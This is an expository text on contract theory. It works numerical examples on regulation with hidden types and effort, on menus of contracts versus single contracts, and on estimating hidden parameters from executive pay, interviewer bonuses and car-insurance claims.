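Suppose a regulator faces two equally common kinds of firm, with intrinsic costs of 9 and 10 (all figures are in millions). Saving e takes effort that the manager values at e²/4, so the efficient saving is 2, with an effort cost of 1. If the regulator knew each firm's type, it would pay the efficient firm 7 + 1 = 8 and the inefficient one 8 + 1 = 9, or 8.5 on average. Without that knowledge, it could offer every firm a fixed price of 9, but the efficient firm would then keep a surplus of 1 after production and effort costs.

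The regulator offers the firm a choice between a fixed price of 8.5 and a cost-sharing contract that pays 4.75 plus half of the firm's costs.

| Intrinsic cost | Contract chosen | Saving | Final cost | Payment | Left after cost and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | Fixed price | 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| **10** | Cost sharing | 1 | 9 | 9.25 | 0 |

The firms choose differently because the efficient one keeps all of its advantage of 1 under the fixed price but only half of it under cost sharing. The inefficient firm would lose 0.5 under the fixed price. The efficient firm would save 1 under cost sharing, lower its cost to 8 and earn 0.5. It earns the same under the fixed price, so a slightly higher fixed price would make it prefer that contract. Once the choice has revealed β, the regulator subtracts the final cost from it to get the manager's saving, which is 9 − 7 = 2 for the efficient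 firm and 10 − 9 = 1 for the inefficient one.

The 0.5 that the efficient firm keeps is an *information rent*, which it earns only because the regulator doesn't know its type. The regulator could reduce the rent by reimbursing more of the inefficient firm's costs, but that firm would then save even less. At the shares above, the average payment is 8.875, which is 0.375 more than with known types. Of this difference, 0.25 is rent and 0.125 comes from the inefficient firm's weaker effort. Laffont and Tirole found the best compromise between rent and effort for a range of types and showed that firms should share cost overruns linearly, as they do here.

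The subtraction is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of effort costs. Consider a firm with an intrinsic cost of 8.5 whose manager finds savings harder, so that they cost him e²/3. He prefers the fixed price, which leaves him 0.75 against 0.69 under cost sharing. He saves 1.5, and the final cost is 7. The regulator sees the same choice and the same cost as before, and wrongly concludes that the firm had an intrinsic cost of 9 and saved 2. (Econometricians who estimate this model from contract data need a similar assumption.)

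An efficient firm may also hide its type if it expects the regulator to use the information later. Suppose the same firm will carry out a second, identical project. If it has shown itself to be efficient, the regulator will offer it 8 for the second project, which leaves no rent. If it chose cost sharing the first time, the regulator will take it for inefficient and offer 9, which leaves it a rent of 1. To make the efficient firm reveal itself, the regulator would have to raise the first fixed price by 1, to 9.5. The inefficient firm would then take that contract too, keep 0.5, and turn down the second project. Paying more under cost sharing to keep the inefficient firm there doesn't help, because it attracts the efficient firm just as strongly. Laffont and Tirole (1988) analyse this *ratcheting*, in which good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow, and the pooling of different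 types on one contract. A regulator who could credibly promise to ignore the first choice would avoid the problem.

### When one contract for everyone is best

Menus are much rarer in practice than in theory. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, cite evidence that the vast majority of construction contracts are variants of fixed-price or cost-plus-fee contracts, with no menu. They argue that offering a single contract may be the most profitable option.

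Repairs by the able boiler technicians hold 90% of the time if they work diligently and 60% if they idle. For the less able, the rates are 60% and 30%. Diligence costs either type £30, and a repair that holds is worth £200 to the manager. She offers a choice between a bonus of £110 with no fee, and a fee of £40 with a bonus of £20. This menu separates the types perfectly. Able technicians take the large bonus and work diligently, which leaves them £69 on average. Less able ones take the fee and idle, which leaves them £46 on average instead of the £36 they could get from the large bonus.

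But the manager would do better to withdraw the fee. Even if the less able technicians kept idling, their average pay would drop from £46 to £33, saving her £13 a job. The larger bonus makes them diligent, which adds another 0.3 × (£200 − £110) = £27, so she gains £40 in total on each of their jobs.

Gottlieb and Moreira prove that this argument holds for any menu of contracts when there are two outcomes, the agent is risk-neutral, and his pay can't fall below zero. An agent always picks the contract that pays him most for the effort he intends to make, so offering a choice costs the principal money. He won't quit if she removes the contract he prefers, because he can idle and lose nothing. But if the less able technicians could earn £40 elsewhere, they would quit when offered only the large bonus, which would leave them with £36.

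The manager can no longer learn a technician's ability from his choice of contract, but she can now infer it from his repairs, as she could with the £120 bonus, if she is right about the cost of diligence.

With more than two outcomes, the result requires *multiplicative separability*, which means that effort by any type shifts the probabilities of the outcomes in the same proportions. This condition fails for salesmen with different specialities. Suppose an idle salesman sells nothing half the time, a loan a quarter of the time and insurance a quarter of the time. For £50 worth of effort, a loan specialist can raise his chance of selling a loan to a half, and an insurance specialist can do the same with insurance. If each can choose a contract that pays £200 for his own product and nothing for the other, he works for an average of £100. A single contract would have to pay £200 for either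 product, which costs £150 on average. Gottlieb and Moreira use a similar example to show that a menu of contracts can be best, but also prove that a single contract usually remains optimal when the condition holds only approximately.

Hidden effort is essential to the argument. In another of their examples, one type succeeds with probability 2/3 at an effort cost of 1, and the other with probability 1/3 at a cost of 2/3. If the principal can see effort, she pays the first type 3/2 for each success and the second type a flat 2/3 for working. Each type prefers its own contract and neither earns any rent. If effort is hidden, the flat payment gives neither type a reason to work, and the best menu contains only one contract.

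Laffont and Tirole's model avoids this difficulty because its costs contain no noise. A regulator who knows the firm's type can calculate its effort exactly from its cost, so Gottlieb and Moreira, following Laffont and Martimort, classify the model as "false moral hazard". Noise alone doesn't stop the menu of contracts from working, since risk-neutral firms care only about average payments. The problem is harder when the agent also has private information about how effort affects the odds of each outcome. Gottlieb and Moreira's earlier paper, *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2013), studies this case with two effort levels and two outcomes. The types least likely to succeed all get the same flat payment, and under some conditions the principal offers at most two or three contracts even when there are infinitely many types.

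Even where a full menu is best, a short one may capture most of the benefit. Gottlieb and Moreira report other economists' calculations that a pair of simple contracts achieves about three quarters of the possible surplus within Laffont and Tirole's framework.

### Lying about ability and then idling

A principal who offers a menu of contracts has to stop the agent from choosing the wrong contract and from choosing the wrong effort. Ruling out each one separately may not be enough, because the agent can do both at once.

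To see how, let diligence cost able technicians £30 but less able ones only £20. The manager wants everyone to be diligent. She offers a bonus of £110, meant for the able, and a £22 fee with a bonus of £80, meant for the less able. The less able technicians do as she hopes. An able technician has four options:

| | Diligent | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the £110 bonus** | £69 | £66 |
| **Takes the fee and £80 bonus** | £64 | £70 |

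The more able technician does best by taking the other contract and idling, though he wouldn't gain from doing only one of these. When he does both, his repairs hold 60% of the time, as the manager expects of a diligent but less able technician, so both his choice of contract and his record mislead her. She can prevent this by raising the larger bonus to £112, but only if she thinks to check whether he would gain by both switching contracts and idling.

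Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, deal with these *double deviations* by also specifying what each type would do after choosing a contract meant for someone else. They assume, as in the flexible model described earlier, that the agent can choose any distribution of output at a cost. To test a menu, they consider an agent whose productivity rises gradually, lowering his cost of work at each step. His total benefit from this rise must be at least as large if he reports each new level honestly as if he keeps reporting his starting level. Together with conditions on pay, this requirement determines exactly which menus work.

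In some settings, the agent's choice of contract and his output together reveal both his type and his effort. Castro-Pires and colleagues find that if unpredictable output costs a risk-neutral agent more to produce than steady output with the same average, the best menu consists of output targets, each with a bonus for reaching it. Each type picks a target and hits it with certainty, so the principal can detect any departure from the agreed effort. Agents then earn rent only for revealing their type. Laffont and Tirole's regulator could do the same by requiring a final cost of exactly 9 under cost sharing. The efficient firm could then imitate the inefficient one only by saving nothing, which would leave it 0.25, so the fixed price could fall from 8.5 to 8.25. In other settings, noise partly hides the agent's effort.

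*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) extends the earlier test for implementable actions to agents whose cost of effort is private. A plan that assigns an action to each type is implementable if and only if no weighted combination of types and actions produces the same outcomes at a lower total cost. When the principal can see actions, she only needs agents with lower costs to do more work. That isn't enough when actions are hidden. For example, a plan in which low-cost technicians do the full test and high-cost ones do the part test meets this condition, but it can't be implemented if a technician can produce the same outcomes as the part test at a lower cost by tossing a coin.

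*Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Chade and Swinkels, 2021) gives conditions under which double deviations don't undermine a two-step solution. The principal first finds the cheapest way to induce each effort from each type, as if she knew the types, and then designs the menu using those costs. It is enough that the effort she asks for rises so fast with ability that abler agents find the last unit of effort more burdensome. She can then use the standard contracts based on likelihood ratios, even if agents are risk-averse. The conditions are fairly easy to meet when agents have good outside options.

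### Using what agents know about each other

A principal who offers a menu of contracts pays an information rent. Cremer and McLean showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) that she can sometimes avoid this rent by making agents bet on one another's types. The method also applies to regulation.

Suppose there are two firms of the kind described above, and each thinks the other has the same intrinsic cost as itself with probability 2/3. The regulator offers a fixed price of 8, or a fixed price of 9 with a bet attached. A firm that takes the bet receives 1 if the other firm also asks for 9, and pays 2 if the other firm accepts 8. If the other firm chooses honestly, an inefficient firm expects to break even on the bet, since (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 2 = 0. An efficient firm expects to lose (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 1 = 1, which cancels its gain of 1 from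 the higher price. Each firm therefore takes the price meant for it. The regulator learns both types, both firms make the efficient saving, and the average payment is 8.5, the same as if the regulator had known the types from the start.

The general condition concerns each type's *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the other agents' types. If honesty has to be an agent's best choice only when the others are honest, no type's belief may be a weighted average of the beliefs of his other possible types. If honesty has to be best whatever the others do, the beliefs of his possible types must be linearly independent. The same two conditions applied earlier to the rows of an outcome matrix, which contained outcome probabilities instead of beliefs. If an agent has only two possible types, both conditions require only that their beliefs differ.

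The two types' beliefs may differ only slightly, which is why Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, call the result fragile. The stakes must then be very large. If each firm thinks the other is of its own type with probability 0.51, the bet has to pay 24.5 or cost 25.5, on a project worth about 9. A firm with limited funds could not accept that bet, and a risk-averse firm would not want to. Even at the original stakes, two efficient firms could collude by both asking for 9. Each would gain 1 from the price and another 1 from the bet.

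Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, accepts risk-neutral agents with unlimited funds who never collude, but objects to the assumption that no two types share the same belief. The principal needs this assumption because the bets reveal what an agent believes, and he infers the agent's type from those beliefs. An efficient firm may have found a cheaper method of its own and, like the inefficient firms, think that the other firm is probably inefficient. It then expects to break even on the bet, so it asks for 9 and keeps 1. No bet on the other firm can separate it from an inefficient firm, because both assess every such bet the same way. The regulator has to go back to cost sharing and pay a rent.

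Neeman's example is a group of people who must share the cost of a public good. He adds a type who places no value on the good but has the same beliefs about the others as someone who does. People who value the good can then pretend to be this type, and free-riding returns. As the group and the total cost grow together, the chance that the group provides the good falls to zero, even if the good is worth far more than it costs.

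How often beliefs reveal preferences depends on what the principal considers possible. If she fixes the number of types, almost any choice of probabilities gives each type a different belief, and she can extract the full surplus. Heifetz and Neeman's *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) lets her be unsure which model is right and reaches the opposite conclusion. If she gives any weight to a model in which two types share a belief, her overall model includes those types, and full extraction fails. This describes a real principal better, since she could hardly rule out every such pair. But full extraction is a demanding standard, and in Neeman's two-person example the inefficiency shrinks to zero as the type that causes it becomes rarer.

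## Recovering the hidden parts of a contract model from data

In most of the models so far, the principal knows the agent's cost of effort and how effort changes the probability of each outcome. An outside analyst with records of pay and profit knows neither. She wants to estimate the agents' cost of effort, how much their types vary and how much they dislike risk.

All the agents in an analyst's data may have behaved in the same way. If shareholders pay all chief executives enough to make them work hard, no firm's profits show what happens when a chief executive shirks. But the shareholders presumably had some idea, because they wrote the contracts to prevent shirking. If the analyst assumes that they chose the cheapest contracts that would do so, she can infer the consequences of shirking from the contracts.

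In the basic model, nearly any pay schedule is optimal for some distribution of outcomes. This is a weakness of the model, but it lets an analyst look for the distribution that would make an observed schedule optimal.

### What executives' pay reveals about shirking

Gayle and Miller (2015), in *Identifying and Testing Models of Managerial Compensation*, work out how much of a contract model can be recovered from data. In their simplest model, a chief executive either works hard or shirks, and the shareholders care only about average profit after pay. The executive's utility from pay w is proportional to −e<sup>−γw</sup>, where γ measures his dislike of risk. We assume for now that the analyst knows γ.

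1. Everyone in the data works hard, so the profit records give f<sub>H</sub>(x), the distribution of profit under hard work. Comparing pay with profit gives the pay schedule w(x).
2. The best contract ties pay to f<sub>L</sub>/f<sub>H</sub>, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. With this utility function, the formula rearranges to f<sub>L</sub>(x)/f<sub>H</sub>(x) = A − Be<sup>γw(x)</sup>, where A and B are unknown constants.
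3. Two conditions fix the constants. The shirking probabilities must add up to 1, so the ratio must average 1 under hard work. Gayle and Miller also assume that a shirker has practically no chance of truly extraordinary profits, so the ratio falls to 0 as pay approaches its maximum, w̄.
4. Under the best contract the executive is only just willing to take the job, and only just willing to work hard. These two equalities give the fixed wage he would need for working hard and the lower one he would need if he could shirk. The difference is his cost of effort.

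The result of the third step is

f<sub>L</sub>(x)/f<sub>H</sub>(x) = (e<sup>γw̄</sup> − e<sup>γw(x)</sup>) / (e<sup>γw̄</sup> − E[e<sup>γw(x)</sup>]),

where E is the average over the profits in the data. Multiplying by f<sub>H</sub>(x) gives the distribution of profit under shirking, which nobody has observed.

Suppose a firm earns £5 million, £6.25 million or £7.5 million before paying its chief executive, who gets £1 million, £2 million or £3 million respectively. The analyst tries two values of γ, measured per million pounds. To avoid an even chance of winning or losing £1 million, the chief executive would give up about £320,000 if γ is 0.69 and about £540,000 if it is 1.39.

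| Profit before pay | Pay | Chance under hard work | Chance under shirking, γ = 0.69 | Chance under shirking, γ = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **£5m** | £1m | 25% | 43% | 38% |
| **£6.25m** | £2m | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| **£7.5m** | £3m | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The executive's effort costs him the equivalent of about £340,000 with the lower γ and about £230,000 with the higher one, and both versions fit the records perfectly. Miller (2020), in *Identifying and Estimating Models of Optimal Contracting*, a set of lectures on this method, describes the two kinds of manager an observer can't tell apart. One tolerates risk but finds the job unpleasant, while the other dislikes risk more but enjoys the job more.

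The method relies heavily on the assumption about extraordinary profits. If the analyst applied it to the boiler repairs, where the only outcomes are success and failure, the formula would put an idle technician's chance of success at zero whatever the manager paid, even though 60% of an able but idle technician's repairs hold in the example. With more outcomes, the pay schedule does contain information about shirking, but the analyst still needs an outcome she is confident a shirker can't produce.

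### Narrowing down risk aversion

The shareholders could have paid a fixed wage and let the executive shirk. Since they didn't, hard work must add at least as much to average profit as it adds to average pay.

In the example, if γ is 0.69, hard work adds £536,000 to profit and £515,000 to pay, so the shareholders were right to pay for it. If γ is 1.39, it adds £481,000 to profit and £553,000 to pay, so they would have preferred to let the executive shirk. The analyst can therefore reject the higher value. The cutoff is about 0.84, which corresponds to an executive who would give up about £380,000 to avoid the £1 million bet.

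In an earlier draft, Gayle and Miller (2012) prove that this inequality is the only further restriction the simple model puts on γ. Every value that satisfies it fits the data equally well, so more records from identical firms can't narrow the range. The model can still fail, because some combinations of pay and profit violate the inequality for every positive γ.

Other kinds of data help more. A person's willingness to enter one lottery doesn't reveal his attitude to risk if entering also brings unknown perks. Two different lotteries with the same perks are more informative, because if he is only just willing to enter each, he must find them equally attractive. An executive's pay in good times and his pay in bad times are two such lotteries if his tastes stay the same when his firm's prospects change. Miller uses changes in bond prices similarly in a version of the model where executives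 save, because interest rates affect how an executive values a risky payment.

### What Gayle and Miller found

Gayle and Miller wanted to know whether shareholders can rely on a firm's accounts when setting its chief executive's pay. Their 2012 draft describes roughly 27,000 observations from 1993 to 2005, covering about 4,700 chief executives at 2,600 publicly traded firms.

If the shareholders can verify the accounts, they can adjust the contract to the firm's prospects. If they can't, an executive may gain by making good prospects look poor, so that ordinary results seem impressive. The contract must then make it worthwhile for him to report honestly. It must also deter another double deviation, in which he both understates the prospects and shirks. Gayle and Miller show that when these constraints affect the contract, the best contract leaves the executive better off when prospects are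 good, even though he didn't create them.

Gayle and Miller reject every model in which shareholders can verify the accounts. They also reject a model in which only effort is hidden and executives can manipulate the accounts, unless average pay can be negative. In an earlier draft, they could reconcile verifiable accounts with the data only by assuming that a chief executive would pay to work at a firm in poor shape.

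Gayle and Miller (2009) used a similar model to study why executive pay had risen so much over 60 years. They found that growth in firm size explained most of the rise. Conflicts of interest are greater in large firms, so shareholders tie pay more closely to results, and executives want compensation for the extra risk. Executives hadn't become much more cautious. According to Miller's lectures, those in the earlier sample would have paid about $241,000 to avoid an even bet of $1 million, and those in the later one about $249,000.

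Those estimates assumed that profits follow a truncated normal distribution whether executives work or shirk. Miller asks how much the results depend on this assumption and presents the method above as a way to find out.

### A regulated firm's type and effort

An analyst can use the same reasoning to recover hidden types. Suppose she studies the regulator from the previous section, who offered firms a fixed price of 8.5 or a contract that paid 4.75 plus half of their costs (all in millions). Firms that took the fixed price had final costs of 7, while those that took cost sharing had final costs of 9 and so received 9.25. The analyst can't see either group's intrinsic costs, but she assumes that the effort needed to save e gives a manager a disutility of ke², for some unknown k.

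Under cost sharing, a firm keeps half of each saving, so its manager works until the last unit of saving costs him 1/2, or 2ke = 1/2. The regulator pays this firm no more than necessary, so the 0.25 it receives above its cost must exactly cover the effort, and ke² = 1/4. The two equations give e = 1 and k = 1/4, so the firm's intrinsic cost is 10. Under the fixed price, a manager works until 2ke = 1. With k = 1/4, he saves 2, so his firm's intrinsic cost is 9.

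Perrigne and Vuong (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, show how to recover the hidden parts of a contract model without assuming a formula such as ke² for the cost of effort. They extend Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model so that demand and costs can vary at random. Data on prices, demand, costs and payments then identify the demand and cost functions, the payment rule, the manager's cost of effort, and the joint distribution of firms' types and the random shocks. The argument depends on Laffont and Tirole's result that different types of firm end up with different terms, so a firm's terms reveal its type.

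Perrigne and Vuong need additional information to find the cost of public funds, which is the harm done by raising a pound in tax. A regulator may weaken an inefficient firm's incentives because this cost is high, or because efficient firms are common and their total rent is large. To distinguish between these explanations, the analyst needs an *instrument*, an outside variable that affects some parts of the model but not others.

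The example's weak point is its assumption that the regulator pays no more than necessary. Suppose it overpays by 0.1 on both contracts. The firms behave exactly as before, but the analyst attributes the extra money to effort. She concludes that the managers saved 1.4 and 2.8 instead of 1 and 2, and that the firms' intrinsic costs are 10.4 and 9.8. This overstates the savings by 40% and understates the difference between the firms' intrinsic costs by 40%.

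The analyst might catch this mistake, because if her figures were right and the regulator wanted to minimise payments, it should have let the inefficient firm keep about 79% of its savings instead of half. Perrigne and Vuong derive testable restrictions for their general model that may help detect such errors.

### When the contract isn't the best one

Such tests can't catch every mistake. In the executive example, pay rises in a straight line, by £1 million for every £1.25 million of profit. A board might choose a straight line because it is easy to explain. The analyst would still calculate a distribution of profits under shirking, and every γ below 0.84 would still pass her test, but her figures would reflect only the board's preference for simple formulas. She couldn't check them against the profits of firms whose executives shirked, because her data include no such firms.

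D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, wanted to measure how much an employer loses by using a simple contract. They relied on a change in pay, because assuming that the contract was the best possible one would have presupposed the answer.

The employer was Insee, the French statistical institute. It paid interviewers a small fee for each household on their list, plus a bonus for each interview they completed. For its October survey of living conditions, the bonus was about €20.2 in 2001 and 2002, and €22.9 in 2003. Among families, the average response rate rose from 79.8% in 2002 to 83.1% in 2003. (The 2003 survey deliberately included more families, who are easier to reach, so the comparison leaves out other households.)

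In D'Haultfœuille and Février's model, each interviewer chooses a probability y of completing an interview. Her cost per household is θC(y), where C is the same for everyone and θ is her type, which includes how difficult her area is. She chooses the y at which her marginal cost, θC′(y), equals the bonus.

An interviewer who completes 12 interviews out of 15 may have aimed for 80%, or she may have aimed for 70% and been lucky. If her lists were long enough, luck would average out. D'Haultfœuille and Février show that if lists can be arbitrarily long, the data identify the distribution of chosen probabilities across interviewers. If the longest list has n households, the data identify only the first n moments of that distribution, which are the averages of y, y² and so on up to y<sup>n</sup>, where y is the chosen probability. Insee's longest lists had at least 50 households, and they find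 that the limit makes little difference to their estimates. The data still don't reveal the choice of any particular interviewer with a short list.

With data from a single bonus, the analyst can't separate the distribution of types from the cost of effort. If some interviewers achieve 90% and others 70%, their types may differ greatly while the marginal cost of effort rises steeply, or their types may be similar while it rises slowly. D'Haultfœuille and Février prove that any rising marginal cost curve fits the data if the analyst chooses the distribution of types to match.

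### What one change of bonus identifies

The higher bonus leads every interviewer to aim higher but doesn't change their ranking. Suppose the median interviewer aimed for 80% under the old bonus and 83% under the new one. The bonus rose by about 13%, so C′ must be 13% higher at 83% than at 80%. The analyst then finds the interviewer who aimed for 83% under the old bonus. If the interviewer with the same rank aimed for 86% under the new one, C′ must rise by another 13% between 83% and 86%.

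The analyst can continue in both directions until she runs out of interviewers. D'Haultfœuille and Février estimated 14 points this way, and the figures of 80%, 83% and 86% match the cost curve they eventually fitted. Between neighbouring points they know only that marginal cost rises, so the curve is partially identified. The distribution of types is known at a corresponding set of points and bounded elsewhere. The scale of θ and C is arbitrary, because doubling everyone's θ and halving C would leave everyone's costs the same.

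This method works even if Insee's contract isn't optimal, but the bonus must have changed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. If Insee had raised the bonus because families were becoming harder to reach, the analyst would underestimate how strongly interviewers respond to money. D'Haultfœuille and Février point out that Insee didn't change the bonuses for its other surveys that October, and they find no significant shift in the kinds of housing that interviewers covered. They trace the cost curve using only interviewers who worked both before and after the change, so better recruits can't explain the result.

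To calculate what Insee lost by using a simple contract, they needed the whole cost curve, so they chose formulas that fitted the points well. They also needed the value of an interview to Insee, which they inferred to be about €111 in 2003 by assuming that Insee had picked the best bonus it could within its simple scheme. This step therefore relies on the assumption of optimality again, though in a weaker form.

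On these assumptions, the simple contract gave Insee 16% less than the best possible one. Not knowing the interviewers' types reduced what Insee could achieve by 22% compared with full information. Seeing only the number of completed interviews, and not the probability each interviewer aimed for, reduced it by less than 0.01%. D'Haultfœuille and Février cite two earlier estimates of the loss from simple contracts, 3% in one study and about 50% in another, and their 16% lies between them. The loss evidently varies a lot between settings, or between methods.

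### Predicting the effects of an untried contract

A manager may not need to know workers' cost of effort, or how effort affects output, to improve their contract. Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, show how much a manager who knows neither can learn by giving some workers a slightly different contract and comparing the results. They assume that she does know how workers value money.

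Suppose a principal employs students to sell knife sets door to door for £10 a set. Each day a student sells none with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.3. She raises the rate to £12 for some students, chosen at random, and the probabilities for those students change to 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35. Their average daily sales rise from 1 to 1.1. If each set earns her £50 before commission, her daily profit per student on the higher rate rises from £40 to £41.80.

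She can also use the same test to learn about contracts she hasn't tried. The extra effort reduced the chance of selling nothing by 5 percentage points and raised the chance of selling two by the same amount. That effort would have added £1 to a student's average pay at the old rate, and it adds £1.20 at the new rate. So raising the reward by 20p was enough to bring about the extra effort.

Suppose she keeps the £10 rate and adds a £3 bonus for selling two sets. The same effort would earn a student who cares only about average pay an extra 15p, so she can expect about three quarters of the response, or an extra 0.075 sets a day. A £3 bonus for selling at least one set would have the same effect on effort, but she would pay it on about 74% of days instead of 34%. A £3 bonus for selling exactly one set would have no effect.

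Georgiadis and Powell prove that the manager needs only one such test for small adjustments. The test shows which outcomes become more likely with effort and how strongly workers respond when those outcomes pay better, regardless of why the incentive is stronger.

To predict the effect of a large adjustment to the contract, the principal has to extrapolate. Georgiadis and Powell assume that each extra unit of effort changes the probabilities of the outcomes by the same amounts, and that a 1% increase in incentives always raises effort by the same percentage. Under these two assumptions, a single test is enough to predict the response to any contract. D'Haultfœuille and Février at first made no such assumption about the cost curve, and could recover only a set of points and bounds from one change of pay.

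Georgiadis and Powell tested their method on data from an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Some groups earned a piece rate, while others earned a bonus for reaching 2,000 points. Using results from two piece rates, the method predicted average scores with an average error of 0.66% for the other piece rates and 2.71% for the bonus schemes. Scores differed between groups by an average of 6.4%, so the error for the bonus schemes was large relative to the differences between groups.

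The predictions for bonuses were consistently too low because the workers could watch their scores. Many made sure of passing 2,000 points and then eased off, whereas the model assumes they choose their effort once, at the start. Combining a piece-rate group with a bonus group also caused errors when the two had nearly the same average score but very different patterns of scores, because the method wrongly attributed the difference in pattern to effort. The worst prediction from a mixed pair was wrong by 10.7%.

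Even so, the method's recommended contracts were useful. Georgiadis and Powell fitted a more detailed model to seven groups and used it to estimate the best possible contract. On average, a manager who applied the method to data from two similar contracts could get about 68% of the increase in profit that this best contract would bring.

The method needs more test contracts when workers have motives besides pay or several tasks. Workers whose pay didn't depend on their score still averaged 1,521 points, though the basic model predicts zero effort without incentives. The manager needs results from another contract to account for such motives. If workers choose both how much to produce and how carefully, she needs at least two test contracts to predict even small changes, because more effort on quantity may make care harder. Workers who know that the test will determine their future pay may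 also hold back, as the efficient firm did when it feared tougher terms on its second project.

A different problem arises when workers choose their own contracts, since those who choose a bonus may differ from those who choose a fixed wage. *Testing for Moral Hazard When Adverse Selection is Present* (Escanciano, Salanié and Yıldız, first circulated in 2009) shows that outside changes in the menu of contracts can still reveal moral hazard. The test doesn't require the analyst to know how agents sort themselves among the contracts.

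## Telling selection from incentives in field studies

If drivers with more insurance have more accidents, either adverse selection or moral hazard could explain it. Under adverse selection, accident-prone drivers have more reason to buy generous cover. Under moral hazard, drivers with generous cover have less reason to be careful. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori 1999) describes the two as nearly the same story with the causality reversed.

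Suppose half of an insurer's customers have comprehensive cover, and 10% of them have an accident each year, against 6% of those with basic cover. The comprehensive customers may simply be worse drivers, who would have just as many accidents with basic cover. Or all the customers may be alike, and comprehensive cover makes them careless. Both explanations fit the records. But if the insurer replaced comprehensive cover with basic cover, the overall accident rate would stay at 8% under the first explanation and fall to 6% under the second.

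### Testing for a correlation between cover and accidents

The *positive-correlation test* is used to detect adverse selection or moral hazard, without distinguishing between them. Chiappori explains that car insurance suits the test well because contracts are standardised, insurers record accidents precisely, and an analyst can usually obtain everything the insurer knows about a driver.

The analyst needs to know what the insurer knows about drivers because the test has to compare drivers who look identical to the insurer. In the French survey used in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour, 2010), about 40% of new drivers had comprehensive cover, compared with over 70% of those with more than 30 years' experience. New drivers also had the most accidents. An analyst who ignored experience might conclude that drivers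 with more cover are safer, even if the opposite is true at every level of experience.

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, applied the test to French drivers. In effect, they used what the insurer knew to predict each driver's cover and accidents, then checked whether drivers with more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted. They found no such correlation. Adverse selection and moral hazard both predict a correlation, so its absence is evidence against both.

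However, drivers also differ in how much they dislike risk, and this can hide the correlation between cover and accidents. Suppose cautious drivers have an accident rate of 6% with basic cover and 8% with comprehensive cover, while bold drivers have a rate of 8% with basic cover. If the cautious drivers buy comprehensive cover because they dislike risk, and the bold drivers buy basic cover, both groups have an accident rate of 8%. The insurer sees no correlation, even though comprehensive cover has raised the cautious drivers' accident rate by a third.

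Other studies of car insurance disagree about whether the correlation exists, perhaps partly because some analysts reproduce the insurer's information better than others. Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow found evidence of hidden information in 1994, but Dionne and two colleagues found none in similar data from a Canadian insurer once they allowed for nonlinear pricing. In *Asymmetric information in insurance* (2006), Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues showed that the prediction of a positive correlation holds in competitive markets generally, and also when drivers' attitudes to risk are publicly known. They found a positive correlation in a French dataset, along with signs that insurers had market power.

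### Drivers before and after a claim

An analyst can separate the two explanations by following the same drivers over time. French insurers multiply a driver's premium by 0.95 after a year without an at-fault accident and by 1.25 after an accident. A driver who pays €400 will pay €380 next year if he avoids an accident and €500 if he doesn't, so an accident costs him €120. If he has one, another accident would then cost him €150 (the difference between €625 and €475), which gives him more reason to be careful.

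Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues (2003), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance*, show that under moral hazard each driver's chance of a claim should therefore drop after he makes one, then creep up again as his premium falls. (They assume that the premium and the deductible are small relative to his income.)

Fixed differences between drivers produce the opposite pattern. Suppose half of all drivers have a 5% chance of a claim each year and half have a 15% chance, and every driver cuts his chance by a tenth after a claim. Three quarters of the drivers who claim in the first year are the riskier kind, so about 11.3% of first-year claimants claim again in the second year, compared with about 9.7% of the drivers who didn't claim in the first. Past claimants are more likely to claim than other drivers, even though each of them has become more careful.

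Abbring and colleagues separate selection from incentives by comparing drivers with the same number of claims and looking at when the claims happened. Over four years, a driver with a fixed 10% chance of a claim each year has a 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 7.3%, probability of claiming only in the first year. He is equally likely to claim only in the fourth. The two probabilities are equal for any fixed chance, so a mixture of safe and risky drivers also produces the two patterns equally often. But if a claim raises his premium and he responds by cutting his yearly chance to 8%, the probability of a single claim in the first year rises to 7.8%, while that of a single claim in the fourth stays at 7.3%.

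This version of the test assumes that a driver's chance of a claim would stay the same from year to year if incentives didn't change it. But new drivers who improve with practice also have more of their claims early, even if incentives have no effect.

If the insurer records exact dates, the analyst can allow for such changes. Abbring and colleagues write the rate at which a driver makes claims at time t as

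θ(t) = λβ<sup>N(t−)</sup>ψ(t)e<sup>X(t)′γ</sup>.

Here λ is the driver's fixed riskiness, which the analyst can't see, and N(t−) is the number of claims he has made before time t. ψ(t) captures changes over time that affect all drivers alike, and the last factor covers observed characteristics such as age. Each claim multiplies the driver's claim rate by β, which is less than 1 under moral hazard and equals 1 without it.

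They applied the test to 79,684 French contracts and couldn't reject β = 1 at any conventional level. Only 4,831 of the contracts had one claim during the year and 287 had two or more, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The test also can't establish whether there is adverse selection, because λ can include differences that drivers know about and insurers don't.

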